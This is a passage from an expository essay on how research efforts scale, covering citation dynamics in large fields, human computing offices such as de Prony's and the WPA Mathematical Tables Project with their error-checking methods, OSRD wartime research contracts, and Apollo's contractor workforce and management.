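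Chu and Evans found that in large fields, a new paper is unlikely ever to become highly cited, and the few that do don't get there by gradually gathering attention. They also found that new papers in these fields rarely disrupt existing work. They suggest that readers who face too many papers stop judging each one on its merits and instead compare it with ideas they already know. A truly new idea is then hard to relate to those ideas, and it competes with many other papers. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) calls this hypothesis plausible.

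In a supplement to the article, Chu and Evans acknowledge another possible explanation, which they could not rule out. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, and those ideas may then attract more researchers. In that case the stable canon would cause the growth, and the large number of papers might do little harm. Citations are also an indirect measure of progress. Researchers may keep citing an old paper because it is still the best one.

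A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) accepts the paper's argument as it applies to new theories, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test. Its examples are the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, both of which spread quickly through large fields. Scientists could see that they worked without waiting for the rest of the field to agree. If this is right, a surge in results does the most harm where results are hardest to check.

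### Careers and attention

Some of these limits exist because researchers need jobs, salaries and eventually their own grants, and people have to leave when a surge doesn't provide enough of these. AI agents don't need tenure or salaries, so these limits would mostly affect the people around them. But a rush to buy computing power could raise its price, much as research funding raised scientists' pay.

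Limits on attention depend on the readers, whether humans or AI did the research. The squeeze at the NIH hurt careers, and it also left scientists less time to review their colleagues' proposals because they were writing more proposals for each grant they won.

Borjas and Doran compared countries to try to separate the effects of competition for jobs from those of competition for journal space and attention. Mathematicians with Soviet-style interests lost more output in countries that took in more émigrés, which suggests competition for jobs. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world, which suggests competition for space and attention. The main comparison covers only ten countries, and the journal effect is clear for only two of the three measures of overlap, so the comparison can't show which kind of competition mattered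 more.

Even when there are jobs and readers for both, two researchers can still duplicate effort by proving the same theorem, unless someone has divided the work between them.

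## How did human computing offices get reliable results from untrained workers?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Navigators, astronomers and engineers looked up logarithms, sines and other functions in printed tables, and computers worked out the entries by hand. The historian David Alan Grier notes in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (1998) that before 1938 most computing offices employed well-educated assistants who could work independently. In a lecture recorded in PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* (2001), he mentions Maria Mitchell, who calculated for the American Nautical Almanac from home and later became a professor of astronomy.

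Two much larger projects, one in Paris in the 1790s and one in New York from 1938, relied on people who knew little more than addition and subtraction.

### De Prony's three groups

The French revolutionary government divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so it needed new trigonometric tables. It put the civil engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing them, along with a huge set of logarithms. De Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labor and decided to "manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins" (quoted in INCOIS, *The Tables du Cadastre*).

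*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* describes a staff in three groups. Four or five distinguished mathematicians did the analysis and calculated some fundamental values. Seven or eight calculators who also knew analysis handed out the tasks and collated the results. Between 60 and 90 people, depending on the source, did the arithmetic. Many were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution.

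The method of differences let these people fill in a table by addition and subtraction. The method is easiest to see with cubes. In this table of cubes, each difference is the number to its left minus the number above that number.

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
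| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |
| 7 | 343 | 127 | 36 | 6 |

The third difference is always 6, so three additions give the next cube: 36 + 6 = 42, then 127 + 42 = 169, then 343 + 169 = 512. The person adding doesn't have to multiply, or even know what a cube is. The differences of logarithms and sines never become exactly constant, but a formula like this approximates them closely enough over a short stretch of a table.

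A mistake early in a stretch spoils every entry that follows. This makes the work easy to check, because if the last entry matches a value a mathematician calculated separately, the earlier entries are very probably right too.

De Prony's tables filled 19 manuscript volumes. Grier said in a PSW Science lecture that the work took nearly six years, while Peaucelle (2012) dates it to between 1794 and 1797. According to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers Unemployed after the French Revolution*, inflation then kept the tables from being published in full, and the first portions were not printed until 1891. Until then, anyone who wanted to use the tables had to consult the manuscripts.

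### The Mathematical Tables Project

The New York project began as a way to give unemployed people work during the Depression. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created public jobs, wanted a large project that could run indoors, and its leaders had learned that the government had run a computing laboratory in the First World War. In *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America, Grier writes that no successful mathematician would risk their reputation on a relief project. After a long search, the WPA found Arnold Lowan, a Romanian immigrant who taught mathematics and physics at two New York colleges.

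Lowan recruited the project's chief mathematician, Gertrude Blanch, on the bus home from his evening course in relativity. Blanch had a doctorate from Cornell but was working as a bookkeeper, and was taking the course to avoid forgetting mathematics. In an interview quoted in MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*, she recalled that Lowan praised her homework one night and offered her the job the next. The historian Joy Lisi Rankin notes in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that Blanch had also spent 14 years in clerical jobs and risen to office manager. That experience was probably as useful as her doctorate.

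At its peak, the project had 450 computers and 12 mathematicians, or about 37 computers for each mathematician, compared with about seven for each planner under de Prony. Grier says in an interview in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) that the mathematicians in charge had advanced degrees but no chance of a job in mathematics during the Depression because they were women, Jewish, Black or disabled.

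The MAA review of Grier's *When Computers Were Human* describes most workers in the large computing offices as high school graduates who needed work. Some of the New York recruits did not understand negative numbers, and most did not understand division. A few had mental disabilities, and Grier's PSW Science lecture says that some workers thwarted the calculations.

They also had very little equipment. Desk calculators were fairly common by the late 1930s, but the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible, so most of the staff used pencil and paper. The National Bureau of Standards, which sponsored the project, paid for a few secondhand adding machines. According to *Prehistory*, a history by the Bureau's successor, NIST, the project's leaders reserved these for calculating starting values and checking results.

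### From a function to a worksheet

Blanch's planners first had to find a way to calculate each function. No single journal covered the subject, so Blanch sent assistants to three libraries to search the literature of a dozen fields, including astronomy and electrical engineering. The planners then turned each method into a worksheet that the computers followed one operation at a time.

Suppose they wanted the cosine of a small angle *x*, measured in radians. A good approximation is 1 − *x*²/2 + *x*⁴/24. Few of the staff could divide, so the planners could replace division by 2 and 24 with multiplication by 0.5 and 0.0416667. A worksheet might then look like this:

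| Line | Instruction | Result for *x* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy *x* | 0.2 |
| 2 | Multiply line 1 by itself | 0.04 |
| 3 | Multiply line 2 by 0.5 and write the answer in red | 0.02 (red) |
| 4 | Multiply line 2 by itself | 0.0016 |
| 5 | Multiply line 4 by 0.0416667 | 0.0000667 |
| 6 | Add 1 to line 5 | 1.0000667 |
| 7 | Combine line 3 with line 6 | 0.9800667 |

The answer is correct to six decimal places. The red pencil in line 3 replaces a minus sign. The project's computers wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red, and signs on the wall listed the rules that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to add a black number and a red one handed the sheet to the subtraction group, as would happen here at line 7.

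Most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division, according to NIST. Blanch watched how people handled addition and moved the more capable ones to harder operations. A newcomer therefore had only one operation to learn, and the groups could pass sheets along without much discussion. This avoided most of the training and communication that slow down a growing software team.

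The arrangement also worked under other leaders. Time's *Azimuth Project* describes a WPA project in Philadelphia where about 250 relief workers calculated navigation tables under eight supervisors, six of them mathematicians. A navigator could spend up to 15 minutes working out a position by hand, but the tables reduced this to a few seconds.

### Catching mistakes

Blanch found that having two or even three people do a calculation and compare their answers was not enough to check it. Grier explains in his MAA essay that people who do the same calculation by the same method are likely to make the same mistakes. These correlated errors make agreement between workers weak evidence that the answer is right.

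If each computer gets one entry in 100 wrong and the mistakes are independent, two computers will both be wrong on only one entry in 10,000, and even then their answers will usually differ. But if a fifth of the mistakes come from something like a badly printed digit that everyone misreads in the same way, both computers will write the same wrong answer on about one entry in 500, and so would a third.

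Blanch's solution was to run de Prony's method in reverse. De Prony's staff used differences to build a table, while Blanch's took a finished table and calculated its differences. If the entries are right, the differences eventually settle down to a constant. Here is what happens to the cubes if someone miscopies 64 as 46:

| | Correct table | With 64 miscopied as 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343 | 1, 8, 27, 46, 125, 216, 343 |
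| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127 | 7, 19, 19, 79, 91, 127 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 12, 0, 60, 12, 36 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6 | −12, 60, −48, 24 |

The jump in the last row is easy to see, and it shows where the mistake is, because only the fourth cube affects all four third differences. The checker can also work out the correction. A single wrong entry always throws off the third differences by 1, −3, 3 and −1 times the error. Here they are off by −18, 54, −54 and 18, so the entry is 18 too low and should be 64.

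Differencing needs only subtraction, so the people who made the tables could also check them. It catches an error even when two computers misread the same digit, because the wrong value still causes a jump in the differences. But it can't detect a mistake that affects the whole table smoothly. If every value in a table of cubes were 5 too high, the differences would be the same. A wrong formula could also pass, so the mathematicians still had to verify the plan and calculate some values independently.

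Other checks were built into the arithmetic. Mary Clem, who had only a high school education and worked as a computer at Iowa State's statistical laboratory, invented "zero checks", according to a review of Grier's book in The Christian Science Monitor. These were extra sums that came to zero if the work was right. Blanch's methods were also self-checking, much like bookkeeping. Rankin describes worksheets that let workers check one another's work before supervisors, and finally Blanch, reviewed the results.

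The project published 28 volumes of tables by Grier's count and 37 by NIST's. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the NSA, says that users found few if any errors in them. Some errors may have gone unnoticed, but scientists and engineers used the tables for years and had good reason to report mistakes.

### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1947 the project's staff took on a problem posed by the economist George Stigler, who had asked how to meet a person's nutritional needs for the least money, choosing from 77 foods. The mathematician George Dantzig had just invented the simplex method for solving problems of this kind and wanted to test it. The method starts with a diet that meets every requirement, replaces one food with another that lowers the total cost, and repeats until no swap lowers it further.

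Jack Laderman of the Tables Project gave each of nine clerks eight or nine of the foods. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that the system had 9 equations in 77 unknowns and that the clerks needed about 120 working days in total, using hand-operated desk calculators. They found that the cheapest diet cost $39.69 a year. They recorded each round of swaps on a separate worksheet, and Laderman later joined the sheets into one so large that people called it the Table Cloth.

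Stigler had already used a clever shortcut to find a diet costing $39.93 a year. The clerks' diet was only 24 cents cheaper, but their work also showed that no cheaper diet would meet the requirements, which Stigler had been unable to do. These clerks were probably more skilled than the recruits of 1938, since the project had shrunk and kept its experienced people.

### How scientists came to use the tables

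Many scientists distrusted the project because its workers were on relief. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that mathematicians are successful people and the poor are not, so "the poor are not scientists". This critic wanted the money to fund fellowships for up to 30 mathematics students instead. Outside mathematicians ignored Blanch's letters and requests for reviews. Visitors studied the project's methods and set up similar offices at their own laboratories, but never credited the project.

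Some scientists came to support the project because they needed calculations done. The physicists Hans Bethe and Philip Morse brought it problems and recommended it to colleagues. Albert Einstein suggested that his former assistant, Cornelius Lanczos, spend a year there, and NIST reports that respect for the group increased once Lanczos joined the planning committee. Lanczos could improve the planning, but his arrival did not change the thousands of additions already done, so reputation clearly mattered as well as accuracy.

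Sources disagree about how far the acceptance went. NIST says the project never gained much respect among scientists, while Rankin says people celebrated its tables for their accuracy. Both could be true, because anyone could test a page of a table by taking differences, without having to trust the people who made it.

The Second World War brought more work. The WPA ended its support in early 1943, but a smaller group carried on with better equipment, producing navigation and ballistics tables and calculations for the Manhattan Project. Blanch removed units and physical descriptions from secret work so that the staff couldn't guess its purpose. The worksheets made this easy, but without units or descriptions, nobody on the floor could notice if an answer made no physical sense.

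What remained of the project moved to Washington in 1948, as electronic machines began to replace human computers. Blanch went to California to start a computing laboratory, faced a loyalty investigation, and later worked as a senior mathematician for the Air Force. Ida Rhodes, who had helped Blanch run the project, stayed with the Bureau of Standards and became a pioneering programmer, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Ida Rhodes (Hadassah Itzkowitz)*. Two other former members, Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a bestseller among scientific books for nearly 35 years. Many of its authors had learned their skills on the computing floor and in the project's lunchtime seminars.

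### Where worksheets stop helping

The project could absorb hundreds of untrained people because a few experts planned the work and checking the results took little effort. The experts' time was still scarce. Rhodes recalled spending much of the day looking after workers with tuberculosis, epilepsy and other conditions, so Rhodes and Blanch began their own work after everyone had left in the evening.

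Correct arithmetic also can't fix a badly stated problem. In the early 1950s, Dantzig used an electronic computer to plan a weight-loss diet, asking for the foods that would feel most filling, measured by their weight without water. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar because the data listed vinegar as containing no water. Anyone who read the menu could have spotted the mistake, but differencing would not have caught it.

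Worksheets help only once somebody has a method to put on them. Dantzig searched the literature for a way to solve linear programs, the class of problems that includes the diet problem, and asked leading experts including John von Neumann, without success. He then invented the simplex method, work that even 450 clerks could not have divided among themselves. With it, nine clerks could find the cheapest diet in a few weeks.

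## How did wartime research and the Apollo program expand within a few years?

The Mathematical Tables Project could put newcomers to work after teaching them one arithmetic operation, but radar sets and moon rockets needed physicists and engineers, who take years to train. Yet the United States built a huge program of military research between 1940 and 1945, and the number of people working for its space agency grew tenfold between 1960 and 1965. Both could grow this fast because the government mostly paid for people who already worked at universities and companies, instead of hiring and training them itself.

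### Research by contract

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create a committee to apply science to military problems. It began with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and the development of finished equipment.

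OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). The agency itself stayed small, with about 1,500 people at its peak, 850 of them full-time paid employees.

At its first meeting, the committee had decided to contract research out. This was radical, because the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, and many academics feared that federal funding would bring government control. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, found records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 firms, universities and other contractors.

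To find them quickly, the committee surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 about their staff, facilities and current research. Its members relied on the resulting list so heavily that they called it "the Bible". They preferred institutions that would need the fewest new people, buildings and instruments. By October 1941, 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists had taken part in OSRD research.

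The contracts also saved time. OSRD could review a proposal within a week and send a letter of intent, so contractors usually started work weeks or months before they signed anything. A contract described the problem in general terms and set a date for a final report, but left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for about six months, and OSRD informally agreed to extend it if the work went well. OSRD therefore paid for a period of research rather than a specific product, and could regularly decide whether to continue.

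The first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, and several firms refused to sign because they might lose the right to use inventions based on their own earlier work. OSRD then offered many firms the first right to patent their inventions, in return for a free license for military use. It also paid generously toward overhead costs. These terms made it easier for firms to lend their best people, but critics objected that companies were getting private rights to research the public had paid for.

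### Five features of the OSRD approach

*The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) identifies five features of OSRD's work. OSRD concentrated on applied research, put quick results ahead of cost, coordinated the researchers, funded several approaches to the same problem, and helped the military use the results.

OSRD's applied focus began with how it chose projects. Many ideas came from meetings between scientists who specialized in a problem and officers who had faced it in the field. Bush's first condition for a project was that it help win the current war. OSRD therefore gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets, which Bush thought would matter only in later wars.

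Because OSRD wanted quick results, it concentrated its spending at a few institutions. Ten universities received more than 60 percent of its research spending, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23 percent. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that this neglected small companies, independent inventors and less famous universities. Gross and Sampat can't say whether a broader program would have done better, because there was none to compare.

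Coordination mattered most in the search for malaria drugs. In 1942 Japan captured Java, which cut off nearly all of America's supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD's medical committee supported a search for substitutes at firms and universities across the country. A central office cataloged the compounds and circulated results so laboratories didn't unknowingly repeat one another's tests. Companies worried about showing their compounds to rivals, so the office let them submit some in confidence. More than 100 firms and institutions contributed, although Bush wanted them to share more.

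The program tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Some of OSRD's medical trials used prisoners and people living in institutions, which ethics rules would not allow today. The program was fast partly because it put risks on people who had little freedom to refuse.

Secrecy limited coordination elsewhere. OSRD's weapons divisions could share only the information that other divisions needed for their work. The government also ordered many inventors to keep patent applications secret. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), Gross and Sampat report that these orders covered more than half of the applications in some sensitive fields, and up to 90 percent in a few. The orders kept technology from the enemy but also made it harder for other inventors to build on it.

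The clearest example of parallel efforts is the research that led to the atomic bomb. In May 1942, OSRD was supporting five methods of making the material for it: three ways to separate a rare form of uranium and two kinds of reactor to produce plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so the project's leaders proposed pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them. They abandoned one method by spring 1943 and a second soon afterward. In May 1943, OSRD transferred the work to the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the bomb.

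If five methods each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, a program that tries all five has an 83 percent chance that at least one will work. Economists normally count rival teams that reach the same solution as duplicated effort, but when a delay could be disastrous, the extra teams are worth paying for as insurance. They provide much less insurance if the same obstacle could stop them all.

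OSRD also supported efforts to make penicillin both by growing more of the mold that produces it and by synthesizing it from chemicals. For the mold-grown drug, OSRD mostly brought companies together, persuaded reluctant ones to take part and helped them get equipment, while the companies spent their own money. The War Production Board then led the construction of large factories.

Companies made about 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Since one patient needed about a million units, monthly production went from enough for about 40 people to enough for about 650,000. The rival program to synthesize penicillin did not succeed during the war. It may have slowed the successful program, because companies hesitated to build factories that a synthetic process could make obsolete.

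OSRD also organized the testing. While penicillin was scarce, OSRD gave hospitals free supplies in return for detailed case reports, and eventually received reports on over 10,000 patients. The exchange gave doctors a strong reason to send in their results, which a single committee could compare.

Getting new devices into use was often harder than OSRD had expected. Military testers working without experts often designed poor tests, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD began sending scientists into the field with its devices. The scientists had to keep soldiers from giving up on a good device because of an early fault, and from relying on it for jobs it couldn't do. The liaison officers between the military and OSRD also changed posts frequently, a problem OSRD reduced but never solved.

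### The Radiation Laboratory

Radar detects ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. In the fall of 1940, a British delegation brought the United States a device called the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves (very short radio waves). The device made much better radar possible. On November 10, about 20 scientists started work at a new MIT laboratory, called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. MIT did not have a final contract until several months later.

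By January 1941, the Radiation Laboratory's staff were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, the laboratory added a group that worked on jamming enemy radar. This group soon moved to Harvard and became a separate laboratory with about 800 people at its peak. By 1943, the Radiation Laboratory had made enough progress on the basic technology to turn much of its effort to engineering, production and use in the field. It eventually had nearly 4,000 people.

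That is about 200 times the original staff. Even if the laboratory had grown steadily until the war ended in August 1945, its staff would have doubled about every seven and a half months. The Penrose effect, the limit on growth set by how much time experienced managers have, seems to rule out such a rate.

The recruits' backgrounds probably explain much of this rapid expansion. Most were physicists and electrical engineers from universities and companies, ranging from professors to recent graduates. Few Americans had worked on microwave radar, so most recruits had to learn about it, but they already understood the physics or the electronics. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict that people with this background could learn quickly.

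Most of the staff worked in one building, which must have made it easier to learn from colleagues. The laboratory supported more than 100 radar systems, so its leaders could give new groups separate equipment to work on. They placed other staff with contractors, at military bases, near the front and at a branch in Britain. These staff worked out how to install and maintain radar, and trained the military's operators.

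Someone suggested dividing the laboratory among several universities because it was getting too large, but OSRD's weapons committee rejected the idea. The parts of a radar system depended on one another, so separating the people who designed them would make the work less efficient and harder to coordinate. Work on separate fundamental questions could have been easier to spread out. Malaria research didn't have this problem, since one laboratory could test a compound without waiting for another to finish testing a different one.

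The laboratory at first expected to give manufacturers a working model and let them copy it. This failed because few companies had any experience with radar, and those that did were busy with other war work. Companies then began sending engineers to MIT to study a device and prepare drawings before setting up a production line. In the last few years of the war, these engineers often followed a project from beginning to end, and the laboratory's researchers followed it into the factory. People had to move with the project because drawings could not convey everything a manufacturer needed to know.

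### Knowledge from before the war

James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard and a senior OSRD administrator, later said that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Once the war had begun, he said, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account."

OSRD's successes mostly built on existing science. Scientists already knew how radio waves reflect from objects, which is the basis of radar. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mold could stop bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford had purified penicillin ten years later. The program to synthesize penicillin had money and able chemists, but when it began, nobody knew the molecule's structure. It produced no usable drug during the war, though its findings helped chemists develop important new forms of penicillin in the 1950s.

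The malaria program is an even better example. It ran an enormous search for drugs, but troops took atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, which included discolored skin, and generals were reluctant to force them to take it. By 1943 OSRD's research had shown that it was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur ordered his troops to use it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. The search also produced chloroquine, a much better drug, but it came too late for the war.

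Nuclear fission is a partial exception. OSRD paid for basic measurements and experiments because a bomb might decide the war. But physicists had shown before the war that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. Conant's point is that an institution can't count on finishing basic research in time during an emergency, not that such research is useless then.

### The long-term effects of wartime research

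In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat measured how this surge affected American invention after the war. They grouped patents by county and technology, so electronics and chemistry patents from the same county were in separate groups. For each group, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in groups with high and low shares.

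The groups had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 those with the most OSRD research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with none. The growth did not come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. It was also about the same whether places received more or less government research money after the war. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work created centers of expertise that attracted other companies and encouraged people to start new ones.

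The most extreme example of this pattern is communications patents in Middlesex County, where MIT is located. They increased nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their prewar level afterward, and by 1965 had risen again to more than ten times that level. Anyone evaluating the program in 1950 might have concluded that its effect was over.

The gains from wartime research came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, under which places that start with more knowledge should benefit more from new knowledge.

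OSRD didn't choose its contractors at random, so the comparison can't completely rule out other explanations. Some of the gap may also reflect inventors and companies moving their work between counties, which would not increase the national total. But Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies where OSRD was most active, American patenting after the war was over 40 percent higher than the comparison predicted. Wartime research therefore seems to have changed what Americans invented as well as where they invented it.

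### Apollo's borrowed workforce

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, was less than three years old. It had taken over an aeronautics agency with almost 8,000 employees, and it later acquired a team of German rocket engineers led by Wernher von Braun. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* notes that von Braun had been developing rockets for three decades by 1962. These transfers gave NASA experienced managers along with the staff they managed.

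Most of the growth took place outside the agency. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, give these figures:

| | 1960 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 10,200 | 34,300 |
| People working for NASA's contractors | 30,500 | 376,700 |
| Total | 40,700 | 411,000 |
| Contractors' workers for each NASA employee | 3 | 11 |

Private companies accounted for about 90 percent of the workforce in 1965, and universities for less than 2 percent. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, reports that companies' share of NASA's direct contract spending rose from 52 percent in 1960 to 83 percent in 1968.

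Contracting made it easier for NASA to shrink the Apollo workforce as well as to expand it. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a NASA official told members of Congress that Apollo employment had risen rapidly to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 within 18 months. Hiring and dismissing so many government employees would have disrupted the civil service. The workers still lost their jobs, but the contractors had to handle the layoffs.

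The arrangement also created a lot of work for NASA. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* says that NASA's procurement actions, such as placing orders and contracts, rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. The Saturn V moon rocket alone had more than 250 subcontractors. NASA's staff had more than tripled, but each employee had many more outside workers to supervise.

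Supervising contractors required technical skill, and engineers could lose that skill if they only supervised. Von Braun told a House subcommittee that his center spent about 10 percent of its money on work by its own staff, so that they could discuss the contractors' work competently. Cohen and Levinthal later made much the same argument about why companies need their own research. Many government engineers still disliked the shift to supervising. *Moonport* describes launch staff who wanted to work on the hardware themselves and found it hard to switch to managing other people's work.

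NASA's early contracts made supervision even more important. They usually paid a company's acceptable costs plus a fixed fee, so the company had little reason to save money. In 1962 NASA issued guidelines for incentive contracts, which tied the fee to results. A government review that year, led by budget director David Bell, warned that contracting had already weakened agencies' ability to do research themselves. It concluded that officials must keep control over what work to do, who should do it and how much to pay.

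NASA also hired General Electric to help check the reliability of other companies' equipment. Almost a thousand General Electric employees eventually worked on this and on equipment for testing spacecraft before launch. The inspectors were not entirely welcome. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes a NASA manager in Houston who warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without an approved work order. Extra people could increase NASA's review capacity only if the managers in charge of the work let them examine it.

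### Methods from the missile programs

The closest model for Apollo was the Air Force's work on long-range missiles in the 1950s. Levine describes how the Air Force designed missiles, tested them, and built factories and launch sites at the same time. This saved years, but a change to the missile could make a factory tool or a launch pad useless. The missile programs therefore developed strict procedures for managing design changes, and Apollo adopted them. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile program, became Apollo's program director in 1964.

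One of these methods was configuration control, under which nobody could change an approved design without a recorded review. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a spacecraft valve with a more reliable one that weighs two kilograms more. The engineer writes a proposal listing the effects on weight, cost, schedule and neighboring parts. A board that includes the people responsible for those parts then accepts or rejects it. If the board accepts the change, everyone updates their drawings so the records still match the hardware.

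Without such a review, each company might have made sensible improvements that together produced a spacecraft too heavy for its rocket. The review also helped newcomers, who could look up why a part was designed as it was instead of finding someone who remembered. But it caused delays and added paperwork, which von Braun complained was sometimes "overwhelming."

Interface documents defined how one company's equipment connected to another's. For two stages of a rocket, such a document might specify the position of every bolt, the type of each electrical connector and the forces the joint had to withstand. If both companies followed it, each could design its own stage without consulting the other about every detail.

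Interface documents greatly reduced the need for communication. A group of 250 companies has 31,125 possible pairs, but if each company's equipment connects to that of four others, only 500 pairs need a document. The method works only if somebody understands the whole system well enough to write the documents. A mistake in one document could cause errors at two companies, even if both followed it exactly.

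In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programs, decided to fly all three stages of the Saturn V together with the Apollo spacecraft from the first launch. The more cautious way to test a large rocket is to fly the first stage alone, then add the other stages one at a time. Mueller's approach, called all-up testing, saved time because engineers could learn about every part from one flight if everything worked.

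The risk was that an early failure would destroy the later stages before anyone learned much about them. If the three stages and the spacecraft each had a 90 percent chance of working, all four would work only about 66 percent of the time. Levine notes that the decision therefore required stricter quality control and closer monitoring of contractors. NASA had to find more faults on the ground because it would have fewer flights. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts around the moon in December 1968.

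Levine argues that Apollo was not really a crash program, in which managers largely ignore cost and try several solutions to each major problem. NASA mostly chose one design and controlled it closely. Levine compares the moon landing to developing a polio vaccine, which extended existing techniques, rather than to curing cancer, which needs new fundamental knowledge. Being able to extend existing techniques probably explains why NASA needed fewer parallel approaches than the scientists working on the atomic bomb.

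### The 1967 fire

On January 27, 1967, a cabin fire killed astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a launch in an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time.

Many people blamed North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. James Webb, NASA's administrator, also saw a failure inside the agency. According to Levine, Webb believed the staff had misinformed him so badly that an accident became possible, then likely, and finally almost inevitable.

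NASA's rapid growth helps explain how this could happen. In 1963 the agency moved many decisions from its top officials to program offices, field centers and project managers. Work could then proceed without waiting for headquarters, but senior officials depended more on reports from below. By 1965, Levine writes, Webb and deputy administrator Robert Seamans could barely keep up with the information reaching them. Bad news about a contractor had to pass through several layers of people, many of them responsible for keeping to the schedule.

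Webb had begun to strengthen the administrator's office before the fire and went much further afterward. He put Harold Finger, who had led a study of NASA's organization, in charge of a new office that controlled the authorization of every project. Finger also had to make sure that program offices got what they needed and that Webb and Seamans knew about it. NASA began to approve each project on the basis of a single document that stated the project's goals, requirements, resources and milestones and had to match the agency's budget line by line.

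Engineers also redesigned the hatch and replaced much of the flammable material. NASA kept North American as the contractor, and the next Apollo crew flew in October 1968. It is hard to tell how much the management changes contributed to the later successes, since the technical changes happened at the same time. Levine allows that NASA may have succeeded in spite of its organization.

The fire also shows a weakness of configuration control: reviews can prevent unauthorized design changes, but they don't make the approved design safe. People who shared a mistaken assumption about the cabin could follow the procedure correctly and still miss the danger.

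### The economic return on Apollo

Supporters of large research programs often point to Apollo's benefits for the wider economy. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found only modest ones.

NASA chose companies that already had useful technology, and these companies might have grown without its money. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to identify the technologies that spaceflight required. They then used American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries already working on those technologies, and compared their growth up to 1992 with that of other counties and industries.

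In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the companies in these places grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to industries and counties without the technology. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and the companies that grew did not become more productive. Whalley said each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output, and the effects were not much larger in the long run.

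The 30-cent figure is not very secure, because it was $1.60 in the 2023 draft of the same research. Neither version found that the space program made other local companies more productive. Both cover only manufacturing and payments to contractors, so they could miss benefits from NASA's own laboratories or from university research.

Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. This may be right, but OSRD also concentrated on applied research, and its effects on invention lasted for decades. The two results may differ partly because Gross and Sampat counted patents while Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing output. Another possible reason is that far more industries could use advances in electronics and communications than could use a moon rocket.

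### Outside tests and the limits of the comparison

Both programs could judge success without relying on the opinions of the people doing the work. A radar set either detected an aircraft or missed it, and a rocket either reached orbit or didn't. A flight would settle many of the experts' arguments about a design. This made it safer to give thousands of people freedom in how they worked, because tests would expose at least some of their mistakes.

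Such a test can come too late, as it did in the 1967 fire. Its result can also be ambiguous. OSRD found that military testers could try a good device and wrongly conclude that it had failed. An outside test reduces the need for expert judgment but doesn't remove it, since someone has to design the test and interpret the result.

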